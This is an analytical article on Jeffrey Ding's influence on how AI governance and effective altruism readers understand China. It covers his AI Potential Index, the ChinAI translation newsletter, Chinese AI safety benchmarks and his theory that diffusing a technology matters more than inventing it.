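# Jeffrey Ding's influence on how the AI governance community understands China

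## Ding's early work at Oxford and the beliefs about China it disputed

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies emerging technologies and the power of states. Since 2018 he has published ChinAI, a newsletter of translations and summaries of Chinese writing on AI. His early work reached two overlapping communities, AI governance and effective altruism (EA). AI governance concerns the rules and institutions under which people build and use AI. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists were early funders of AI governance research, largely because they feared that very capable AI systems could escape human control.

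Ding came to AI somewhat by accident. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2020, he traced his interest in China to high-school debating in Iowa, where almost every topic came to involve competition with Beijing. He went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and studied Chinese foreign policy in Africa. He then answered a call for interns from the Future of Humanity Institute, which preferred applicants who knew Mandarin or knew about China. The institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's long-term future. It housed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now an independent organisation, where Ding became the lead researcher on China.

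### Why China mattered to this audience

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan set goals for China to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage had a target for the core AI industry's gross output, rising from 150 billion yuan to 400 billion and then a trillion (about $150 billion). One market research firm estimated the industry's size at roughly 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target meant tenfold growth in three years.

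This mattered to people worried about advanced AI because two developers who each expect the other to build it first have a reason to skimp on safety, whether or not they are right. Ding gave grounds for this worry in *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He said that China was probably second only to the United States in AI, and that even if its abilities were overrated, American officials would use it as a bogeyman. His example was a leaked National Security Council memo that justified centralising the US 5G network partly on the ground that China was ahead in AI, without connecting AI to 5G.

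### The index in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) tried to replace such impressions with a description of China's AI development. He split AI development into four drivers: chips, data, research (including researchers), and the commercial sector. For each, he asked what Chinese governments and companies were doing and how well. He combined the answers into an "AI Potential Index".

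Ding expressed each measure as a country's share of the world total, averaged the measures within each driver, and then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A score of 100 would mean one country controlled all of AI.

| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); financing for makers of reprogrammable chips (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
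| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts; presentations at AAAI, a leading research conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–2016); startup funding (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

On Ding's index, China had about half the AI potential of the United States and trailed on everything except data. Ding called the index a first cut and asked readers to focus more on the relative sizes of the numbers than on the numbers themselves.

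The index gives only limited support even for that. Ding had no figure for the American share of the world's data, so he used the number of phone users instead. Some of the inputs also varied widely from year to year. Chinese companies took 11.3% of the world's AI startup funding in 2016 and 48% in 2017, and the index includes only the 2017 figure. Without that figure, China's commercial score drops from 25.9 to 14.8.

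The equal weights are also a guess, though Ding did test them. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the search company Baidu, had argued that data mattered most and that China would therefore end up ahead. Ding asked how much more data would have to count for the two countries' scores to be equal, and answered "over four times" as much as each other driver. His own equation gives a stronger result, about 5.2 times. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other three by *x*, and found that *x* was 2.29, so the ratio between the weights is *x* squared.

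A more serious problem is that the index averages its measures, so a country can make up for a lack of advanced chips by having more phone users. If nobody can train a large model without those chips, more phone users wouldn't help. The index also measures the inputs to AI development rather than AI systems themselves.

Ding told Wiblin and Harris that GovAI's researchers had debated whether to release the index. In October 2019 he showed the table at EA Global London, a conference for effective altruists, and said it was "not a good approximation".

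### Four beliefs and the evidence against them

Ding built the report around four common beliefs that he thought false, and these have aged better than the index.

The first belief Ding disputed was that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council in July 2017. A month earlier, the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund. In 2016 the central government had ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks in a plan for strategic industries, and in February 2017 it added AI to a list of heavily funded "megaprojects", a policy tool it had used since 2006. Ding also found that after the Obama administration published a series of reports on AI in 2016, some Chinese strategists thought China was the one catching up. The 2017 plan was still important. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026), China's top leaders have followed AI closely since that year, which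 fits Ding's view that the State Council had turned scattered efforts into a national priority.

Ding also rejected the view that China was a single actor carrying out orders from the top. His best evidence is that government agencies competed for control of AI policy. An earlier AI plan had given four agencies the job of advancing the industry. The State Council's plan put the implementation office under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and left the other three out. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then issued its own action plan, and the number of offices involved grew to fifteen. Local governments also set their own goals. In the year after the State Council's plan, 15 of China's 31 provincial-level governments published AI plans, and their combined targets were nearly three times the national target for 2020.

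The report also contains a fair amount of evidence of central government power. Beijing named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms, more than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees, and officials had discussed taking 1% stakes that carried board seats. Ding acknowledged this power but denied that it explained most of what companies and cities did. In 2019 he told the Future of Life Institute that he had probably overemphasised government policy and should have looked harder at local firms.

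Ding's evidence against the third belief, that China was winning an AI arms race, was the index and the figures behind it. Four of the ten largest American chip-makers specialised in the graphics processors used to train AI, while none of the ten largest Chinese ones did. He later objected to the phrase "arms race" as well. In naval and nuclear arms races, each side could count the other's ironclads or missiles. AI has no comparable unit to count, and Ding expected countries to compete over how well they absorbed the technology across their armies and economies. His objection undercuts the analogy more than the underlying fear, because two laboratories can rush to be first with a system even when there are no weapons to count.

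The last belief was that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. Ding reported some evidence that supported it. Only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI worked for a Chinese institution, as did only three of the 3,462 researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, all three in Hong Kong. But these numbers measure contact with Western groups. Reading in Chinese, Ding found a November 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and a government think tank that discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations". At a seminar to launch the book, one law scholar wanted early action on AI's legal problems, while another thought the worry excessive. Ding later drew attention to Zhou Zhihua, who runs a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University and had written that researchers should not touch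 "strong AI".

A book chapter and an essay are enough to refute "little to no discussion", but they are weak evidence for any broader claim. They show that some informed people cared, but not whether a company or ministry acted on it. Ding was careful not to overstate the debate in China. He told the Future of Life Institute that China probably had no counterpart yet to the Future of Humanity Institute, and he told Wiblin and Harris that censorship kept some subjects, such as the use of facial recognition against ethnic minorities, out of the debate altogether.

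### How the message travelled

Ding was already close to his first readers, as the report's acknowledgements show. He thanked Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, Luke Muehlhauser of the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing as an affiliate of Ding's Oxford centre. 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organisation, had recommended "China specialist" as a career. Wiblin, its research director, admitted to Ding that people who followed this advice had struggled to work out what to do next.

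In June 2019 Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The hearing record, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), contains his second attempt to measure China's AI capability. He complained of an "AI abstraction problem", in which the term "AI" covers everything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, and he broke national capability down in three ways instead of using an index.

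Ding first compared the two countries' AI inputs and outputs, separating quantity from quality. China led in the number of AI patents and papers, but applicants sought protection abroad for only 4% of patents first filed in China, compared with 32% for the United States. Chinese AI papers drew 15% fewer citations than the world average, while American ones drew 83% more. He then compared layers of the industry. Developers based in the United States led 66% of the world's open-source AI software, the basic tools others build with, while developers in China led 13%. Finally, he compared fields within AI and found China ahead in facial recognition and the United States ahead in self-driving cars. He concluded that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." and advised Congress to stop treating supremacy over China as the only goal. Although the hearing was on trade and military technology,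 he also raised a concern of his Oxford colleagues, telling the commissioners that agencies should plan for accidents and for the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Toner testified beside him. A month later, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) presented Ding to *Fortune* readers as the dissenter from conventional wisdom. The Future of Life Institute's podcast with him followed in August and his EA Global talk in October. 80,000 Hours released its interview with him in February 2020, with an extract from the talk attached. By then, effective altruists interested in AI could come across the four beliefs, and Ding's doubts about his own index, through several of the movement's usual channels.

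### "Years, not months"

Ding returned to the question of China's AI capabilities in June 2023, after ChatGPT had changed what people meant by AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned the Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China pull ahead. In response, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", and that Congress could therefore regulate from a position of strength.

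Toner, Xiao and Ding cited Chinese researchers who had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. They also pointed out that WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model that the press admired for its size, reached its enormous parameter count by combining a series of models, and that Baidu had launched its chatbot with prerecorded examples. They expected several things to keep slowing China down: dependence on American chips (17 of the Chinese models they studied ran on Nvidia hardware and three on Chinese hardware), censorship, heavy regulation, and a habit of adapting foreign research, which they compared to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Ding made the same argument on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *The AI Race*, which discussed whether to slow AI down. The producers corrected his statement that the American chip controls of October 2022 covered only military users,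 since the controls required a licence for any customer in China.

In January 2025, nineteen months after the essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. Either Chinese laboratories had closed most of a two- to three-year gap in those nineteen months, or the gap had never been that wide. The second possibility deserves some weight, because the estimate of the gap came from conversations rather than a measured comparison. The essay did allow that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but its readers would not have expected this to happen so soon.

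Estimates from late 2026 put the gap in months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out systems that companies keep to themselves, so the gap between the best laboratories may be larger, though a claim of "years" is no longer defensible. The Carnegie Endowment thinks American firms have regained some of their advantage over the past year, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

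Limited chips and money still hold Chinese laboratories back, as Ding's 2018 hardware scores would suggest. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Yet these limits had surprisingly little effect on how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones. A country with a small share of the resources can still follow closely behind the leader, which an index of resources could not have shown. The slipstream comparison also still fits, since a rider in a slipstream may be very close to the one in front.

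Toner, Xiao and Ding misjudged how regulation would affect Chinese AI. They thought Beijing's draft rules could prove "a real impediment", but Beijing softened the draft within weeks, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the way China regulated AI allowed it to keep innovating. If the American lead is three months, Congress can no longer assume it has years to spare. But China's record is now decent evidence for what the three wanted to show, that a country can regulate AI and keep up.

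Ding has continued to correct American misconceptions, for instance in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. But his scepticism about Chinese power now depends less on who has the better model. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he bases it on diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread new technology through its economy. That argument holds even if American and Chinese models are only three months apart.

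## How the ChinAI newsletter reached AI governance readers and analysts

Ding could correct American beliefs about China largely because he read Chinese sources that most of his audience couldn't. He started ChinAI to put more of those sources into English. He told Costigan (2020), in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*, that at Oxford he kept finding documents in the Chinese media that nobody else was picking up.

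About a year into the newsletter, Ding described a "language asymmetry" in AI news. When DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, Chinese technology outlets translated and analysed the news within a day or two because they were competing hard with one another. Very little Chinese AI news was translated and analysed in English.

Chinese outlets still pick up Western writing on AI quickly, though sometimes with cuts. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a GovAI fellow, analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published one of the four in January 2026, the WeChat account AI Era (Xinzhiyuan), which Ding was already translating from in 2018, summarised it the next day. Most of the coverage was neutral, but only 43% of the sources mentioned competition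 between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial outlet translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. All four essays were famous and so more likely to be covered, and the study doesn't show how much lesser-known work reaches Chinese readers.

### How Ding makes an issue

Ding describes the *ChinAI Newsletter* as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves". He translates government documents, think-tank reports, journalism and self-published essays. He told Costigan that about half of his translations came from new science and technology outlets that publish mostly through WeChat, about ten of which made AI a main focus.

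Ding chooses most of the sources himself. He occasionally publishes an issue called "Around the Horn", which lists several Chinese articles, and readers vote on which one he should cover next. He had done this 25 times by May 2026, so readers can have chosen the sources for only a small share of the issues. They sometimes choose an article other than the one he wanted. Ding wrote in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that he had hoped for an article about people who resist AI, but readers preferred a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry.

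For a typical issue, Ding puts the translation in a shared online document, where readers can comment on it. In the much shorter newsletter, he explains where the source came from, picks out what he found important, and adds a few links to other people's work. Long documents can take more than one week. For example, he translated the first half of the CAICT paper, promised notes on the second, and asked for volunteers to help translate the full report behind it.

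Ding also checks what he translates. The CAICT paper warned that people could set up KawaiiGPT, a tool for hackers, in under five minutes. Ding paired this warning with an outside analysis that found the tool technically underwhelming. He also suspected that CAICT had mistaken a chess game between two chatbots for Chinese chess.

All ChinAI readers get the same content for free, and those who can afford a subscription pay for one. Ding compares this model to those of the *Guardian* and Wikipedia. Some of the money goes to outside contributors. Ding was already paying contributors in 2019, when an anonymous one wrote *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*.

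### How far it reached

ChinAI had more than 4,000 subscribers after about a year, according to a biography of Ding that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) printed for his 2019 testimony. The USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023) put the figure at more than 12,000 by February 2023, and Ding's CV now puts it above 30,000. Ding published issue #361 at the start of June 2026.

These numbers are large for such a narrow subject. When Ding appeared on a McKinsey Global Institute podcast about three years after starting the newsletter, the host told him there was "a weird corner of the internet where everybody knows you". But most subscribers can't be specialists in AI governance. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in *China-related AI safety and governance* that, as of 2021, only around 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the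 West on AI safety and governance. Subscriber totals are therefore little guide to how much this community read ChinAI.

Better evidence of the newsletter's reach comes from how the community's institutions used it. Ding's 2019 EA Global talk, *Re-deciphering China's AI dream*, drew mainly on more than 70 issues of ChinAI, so effective altruists who had never subscribed also heard its contents. The Future of Life Institute linked to the newsletter from its podcast with him. 80,000 Hours credits Ding with pointing out the translation gap, names ChinAI as one of three valuable efforts to close it, and suggests translation as a career for people who want to reduce risks from AI. It also recommends a syllabus on AI and China that Ding wrote with Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Brian Tse and Chris Byrd.

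### What readers learned about AI safety in China

ChinAI's early issues gave Ding evidence against the belief that hardly anyone in China worried about advanced AI. In mid-2018 he devoted issue #14, *The Bostrom of China?*, to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding's colleagues worked in Nick Bostrom's institute, so they would have recognized the name in the title.

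Zhao separated near-term worries, such as unemployment and AI weapons, from the long-term danger of superintelligence, which he thought could threaten human existence. He proposed some minimum conditions for safety. People would need almost unlimited energy, so that they and a superintelligence wouldn't compete for it. Engineers would build AI systems with a kind of bomb that destroyed any system trying to rewrite its own program. Zhao also wanted a new world politics based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", a Chinese idea of a single order that includes everyone.

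Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, so he asked a professor of political philosophy, who said Zhao was very influential in China. In his 2019 retrospective, Ding discussed Zhao alongside Zhou Zhihua, the Nanjing computer scientist who wanted researchers to stay away from strong AI.

In later issues, Ding turned from what Chinese thinkers wrote to how Chinese institutes tested models. In issue #315, *Abandoned?* (2025), he revisited three Chinese AI safety benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. SuperCLUE-Safety had last added new models in January 2024. The public page for Flames, a test of whether models share human values, had not changed since December 2023. Only CAICT still published regular results. Its first round, in April 2024, had covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency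 to make things up. Ding concluded that CAICT's tests were shrinking in scope.

He repeated this in early 2026 and then withdrew it in March, in issue #351. Ding (2026) explained in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that he had missed CAICT's detailed assessments of models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT had published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. CAICT and Ant Group had also tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning.

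Ding learned more by checking what happened after a launch than most coverage of launches could reveal. His correction also shows that one reader can easily miss something when a Chinese institute publishes its results in several places.

### One translation, six years on

In 2019 Helen Toner translated an interview with Zeng Yi, a leading Chinese researcher on AI ethics, about the Beijing AI Principles. Ding published it in ChinAI with about two pages of his own notes and a link to the five-page translation. According to the headline, Zeng called "value alignment with humanity" AI's biggest challenge. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, was also the main concern of many of Ding's readers.

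Zeng has since become more prominent. He now leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and in April 2026 he joined a panel on existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Readers of Toner's translation would have known his views seven years earlier. In August 2025, volunteers released an updated reading list on China and AI for effective altruists that still included the interview.

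That list gives a rough measure of how much this community relies on Ding compared with other sources. The main ones are:

- Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre where Toner works
- ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast
- Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher on Chinese AI policy
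- DigiChina, a translation and analysis project now at Stanford

The table counts each work once, even if it appears under several headings, and leaves out links inside the compilers' comments.

| Source | Works on the list |
| --- | --- |
| Concordia AI | 21 |
| Ding and ChinAI | 17 |
| CSET | 15 |
| ChinaTalk | 7 |
| Matt Sheehan | 6 |
| DigiChina | 5 |

Ten of Concordia's 21 entries point to parts of one report series, *State of AI Safety in China*. If the series counts as one work, Concordia has 12 entries and Ding has the most, with 17. That is a lot for one academic, given that Concordia and CSET both have staffs. Concordia's entries are mostly about AI safety and its regulation, while Ding's cover a wider range of topics, from venture capital to idle computing centres. Ten of his entries are translations or newsletter issues, and one is ChinAI itself.

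The count probably overstates his reach a little, because Ding commented on drafts of the list and one of its compilers, Saad Siddiqui, has written for ChinAI. The list also includes issue #315, which contains the claim about CAICT that Ding later withdrew.

### The people around the newsletter

Ding's co-authors include Toner, Remco Zwetsloot, Jenny Xiao, Allan Dafoe and Dennis Li. Xiao worked with him twice in 2023, on the *Foreign Affairs* essay with Toner and on a GovAI paper about Chinese language models. Co-authorship doesn't show who influenced whom. Dafoe led GovAI while Ding was there, and is at least as likely to have shaped Ding's thinking as Ding is to have shaped his. Toner had lived in Beijing before she wrote with Ding. In Kumar's *FLI August, 2019 Newsletter*, the Future of Life Institute introduced her and her CSET colleague Elsa Kania as experts on Chinese AI in their own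 right.

Some contributors to ChinAI gave readers close legal analysis of a kind that Ding seldom did himself. Siddiqui compared two drafts of a proposed Chinese AI law for issue #262, and he and Shao Heng tracked changes to a security standard for generative AI in issue #271.

ChinAI sometimes published early versions of translations that later appeared elsewhere. In 2018 it ran part of a lecture on AI that the computer scientist Tan Tieniu had given to the standing committee of China's legislature. The translators then finished the translation for DigiChina, which published the full text as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

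Schneider of ChinaTalk and Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter *Interconnected*, have publicly credited Ding. That is stronger evidence of his influence than a shared opinion, though it doesn't mean that he trained them. Ding also relied on other analysts. In 2018 he thanked Sheehan for telling him about a technology summit, and he used Concordia's newsletter for background on CAICT's benchmark. Tse, his co-author on the syllabus, founded Concordia. These analysts look more like colleagues who read one another's work than a school led by Ding.

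Ding also has financial and formal ties to the community. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants on principles close to effective altruism, gave him $225,000 in 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave him $228,000 in 2026. Since 2025 he has been on the board of GovAI, where he once worked.

The grants show that funders close to effective altruism thought his work worth paying for. They also make his influence harder to measure, because the same community helped pay for his work and then recommended it to its members.

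### What the method can miss

Ding edits ChinAI alone, so it reflects what he notices and has time to read. He wrote issue #351, about CAICT's safety tests, after reading half of a 40-page report. The issue didn't mention that CAICT had overhauled its benchmark a month earlier. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, this was the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul yet and added frontier risks, the dangers specific to the most advanced models. In May, Ding offered readers the benchmark's latest results as a possible topic, but the next issue was about DeepSeek. Readers who wanted to follow Chinese AI safety closely also needed Concordia's newsletter.

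Ding is also limited to what Chinese authors publish. CAICT reported that attacks on one Chinese reasoning model had raised its rate of harmful output by 200%, but it didn't name the model, so Ding could pass on the warning but nobody could use it to choose a safer system. He has even less access to internal company debates and unpublished official advice, and reading more public documents won't make up for that.

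Machine translation has weakened one of the original reasons for ChinAI. Readers who don't know Chinese can now get a usable English version of a WeChat article in seconds, so a translation alone is much less useful than it was in 2018. It is still hard to know which articles to translate and how much weight to give them. Word choice can also mislead readers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Ding writes "safety/security" when he translates CAICT's reports. If a translator chose "safety" throughout, some ordinary cybersecurity tests would look like research on keeping advanced AI under control. Most readers wouldn't know to ask a language model about the ambiguity, though a good one could explain it.

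## Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention

Most issues of ChinAI are about particular Chinese companies, laboratories or policies. In his academic research, Ding studies the more general question of how a new technology makes one country more powerful than its rivals. He argues that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it. He worked on the subject for about seven years, and his book on it, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), won a prize for the year's best book in international relations.

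### The theory

The theory is about general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, keep improving for a long time, and make other inventions more useful. Electricity is the usual example. Ding thinks AI is probably the next general-purpose technology.

Ding (2023), in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, told the USCC that people who assess a country's technology tend to conflate two abilities. Innovation capacity is the ability to produce advances that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is the ability to spread and adopt advances across the economy, wherever they came from. The two often go together, because the country that invents a technique has a head start in using it, but not always. When a rising power is much better at inventing than at spreading, Ding says it has a "diffusion deficit" and expects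 its rise to stall. His example is the Soviet Union after the Second World War, whose impressive science led outsiders to overrate its prospects. The United States had the opposite, a diffusion surplus, in the late nineteenth century, when Germany had better laboratories.

Ding's causal chain starts when someone invents a general-purpose technology. At first it does little for productivity because very few people know how to apply it. Then schools, training institutes and professional bodies, which Ding calls "skill infrastructure", train large numbers of ordinary engineers, who adapt the technology to one industry after another. Productivity rises across the economy, often decades after the invention, and the country that has adopted the technology most widely pulls ahead of its rivals. Skill infrastructure is the most distinctive part of the theory.

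Electric motors show why adoption takes so long. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory floor, which required people who understood both electricity and the factory.

Ding argues against the "leading sector" account, in which a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits while its lead lasts. On that account, a government should fund the best researchers and stop their discoveries from leaking abroad. If Ding is right, it should worry more about whether mid-sized firms in ordinary industries can hire people who can use new technology.

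In the USCC testimony, Ding cited two economic findings to support his argument. By one estimate, 93% of the productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread predicted later productivity better than research spending and patents did. Neither finding shows that training engineers makes the difference, which is why he needed the historical cases.

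### Three contests for economic leadership

In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy think tank, Ding said the book examines how technology could have produced Britain's rise, if technology was the main cause. He said it doesn't try to explain the whole of that rise.

| Contest | Industries a leading-sector account would stress | What Ding thinks was decisive | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
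| Britain and its rivals, First Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles, steam engines | Iron machinery, used in many industries | Britain took the lead |
| United States, Britain and Germany, Second Industrial Revolution | Chemicals, electrical equipment | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States took the lead |
| United States and Japan, late twentieth century | Consumer electronics, semiconductors | Computers, used in many industries | The United States kept the lead |

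Britain is the weakest test of the three because it led in cotton and also had many skilled mechanics, so both accounts correctly predict the winner. Only the timing and spread of the gains can distinguish the accounts. Ding argues that the gains came as machinery moved into many industries, and he credits institutions such as the mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures.

The second contest is more informative because the two accounts point to different countries. Germany dominated the chemical industry and had excellent scientific education, yet the United States became the productivity leader. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers adopted machine tools much more widely. But the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, and the case can't rule out that these were the main reasons for its lead.

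Japan matters to Ding's argument because it never overtook the United States as expected. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, recalls Washington's fear in the 1980s that Japan would do so through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese firms did come to dominate important parts of those industries. But American companies adopted computers faster and in more parts of the economy, including services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

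In an *Asia Policy* roundtable on Ding's book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), contributors disagreed about whether Japan supports his theory. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine thought it offered strong support, since a leading-sector account predicts that Japan would overtake the United States, which didn't happen. David Kang of the University of Southern California thought Japan had too few people to overtake the United States, and that its later stagnation had more to do with a reluctance to reform the economy than with how widely firms used computers.

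Three cases can't settle whether adoption matters more than invention, because each involved different countries in a different century, and many other factors could have affected the outcome. In a statistical chapter, Ding also compares many countries and finds that those with better training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. This supports the link from skills to adoption, but it doesn't test whether adoption changes which country leads.

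Choosing the decisive technology also takes a lot of judgement. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, but Ding attributes America's rise to machine tools instead. Most American factories electrified after 1900, too late to explain a lead that the country was already establishing. His choice is reasonable, and he applies the same test of timing to the other candidates. But he already knew which country had won and when. With several important technologies to choose from in each period, a historian has a fair chance of finding one that spread in the right country at the right time.

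Daniel Drezner of Tufts University pressed the point hardest, arguing that if nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, the theory explains the past but offers little guidance for the present. Ding replied that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early. One method counts the technical fields covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary. The objection now seems weak for AI, at least, since people already use the same models to write software, prove theorems and read medical scans.

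Wei and Solingen raised a harder problem. Ding doesn't say in advance what good skill infrastructure looks like, so it is tempting to conclude from a technology's spread that the institutions must have been good. Ding conceded that he hadn't specified this. He said the institutions have changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, and only their function has stayed the same. Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems can adapt AI to each business, a shortage of engineers will matter much less than it did for machine tools.

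### Measuring China's diffusion deficit

Ding applied the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), which first appeared online in 2023. He presented the same evidence to the USCC in February 2023 and to the Senate's intelligence committee that September. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he extended the argument to language models.

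Ding started with the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted some of these into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's three best universities and the research spending of its three biggest corporate spenders. The diffusion group included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower number is better.

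| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranked almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places. By this measure, both countries have the kind of gap Ding describes, and China's is a little more than twice as large.

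The result depends a good deal on how Ding sorts the indicators. The index lists research collaboration between universities and businesses under "innovation linkages", while Ding counts it as diffusion. His choice is reasonable because such links help new methods spread beyond the laboratory, but they also produce inventions. China does especially badly on this indicator, so moving it to the innovation group would make China look better at diffusion and worse at innovation, narrowing the gap between the two.

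China's size creates another difficulty. Almost any country with 1.4 billion people will have three very good universities and three companies that spend heavily on research. But a large, middle-income country with poor regions will score much worse on indicators of how a typical firm or household is doing. So some of China's gap probably reflects the difference between its best institutions and its average ones. That is close to what Ding wants to measure, since his theory is about breadth, but it means that many big developing countries would show a diffusion deficit even if nothing was wrong with how they spread technology.

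Ding also told the senators that American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of more than 85% in 2018, over twice the rate for Chinese firms. Cloud computing matters because a company that rents computing power over the internet can start using AI without buying its own machines. He also counted the universities that met a low bar for AI teaching, which was employing at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, 159 American universities met it, compared with only 29 Chinese ones. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at American companies also co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers with university researchers as their Chinese counterparts did.

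These comparisons are easier to interpret than the average ranks, and they all support the same conclusion. Ding acknowledged exceptions, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, which China had rolled out on a very large scale. The main weakness is that all the data predate ChatGPT, and the cloud figures were already five years old when he presented them.

Ding described his research on language models as preliminary. It suggested that small and medium-sized Chinese businesses still couldn't use the models cost-effectively. He also pointed out that neither "diffusion" nor "adoption" appeared in the committee's own 2022 report on protecting American innovation.

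Based on this theory, Ding advised Congress to avoid overhyping China and, as he had argued in *Foreign Affairs*, said it could regulate AI without setting the United States back. He also urged Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice from 1972 to 1995, and to fund the unglamorous parts of adoption, such as AI courses at community colleges and advisers who help small businesses use new tools. In the 2025 roundtable, he said the United States would hurt itself by turning away Chinese students, who add to its supply of AI engineers.

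Ding told the senators that his argument was mainly about long-run economic growth and applied less to prestige, control of supply chains or military power, though he has written about military adoption elsewhere. A country with poor diffusion could still build a dangerous AI system.

### Who uses AI now

Newer figures partly make up for the age of Ding's data. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot. In the first quarter of 2026 the figure was 31.3% for the United States and 16.4% for China. The American share had risen by three percentage points since the second half of 2025 and China's by 0.1, the smallest increase of any economy in the report.

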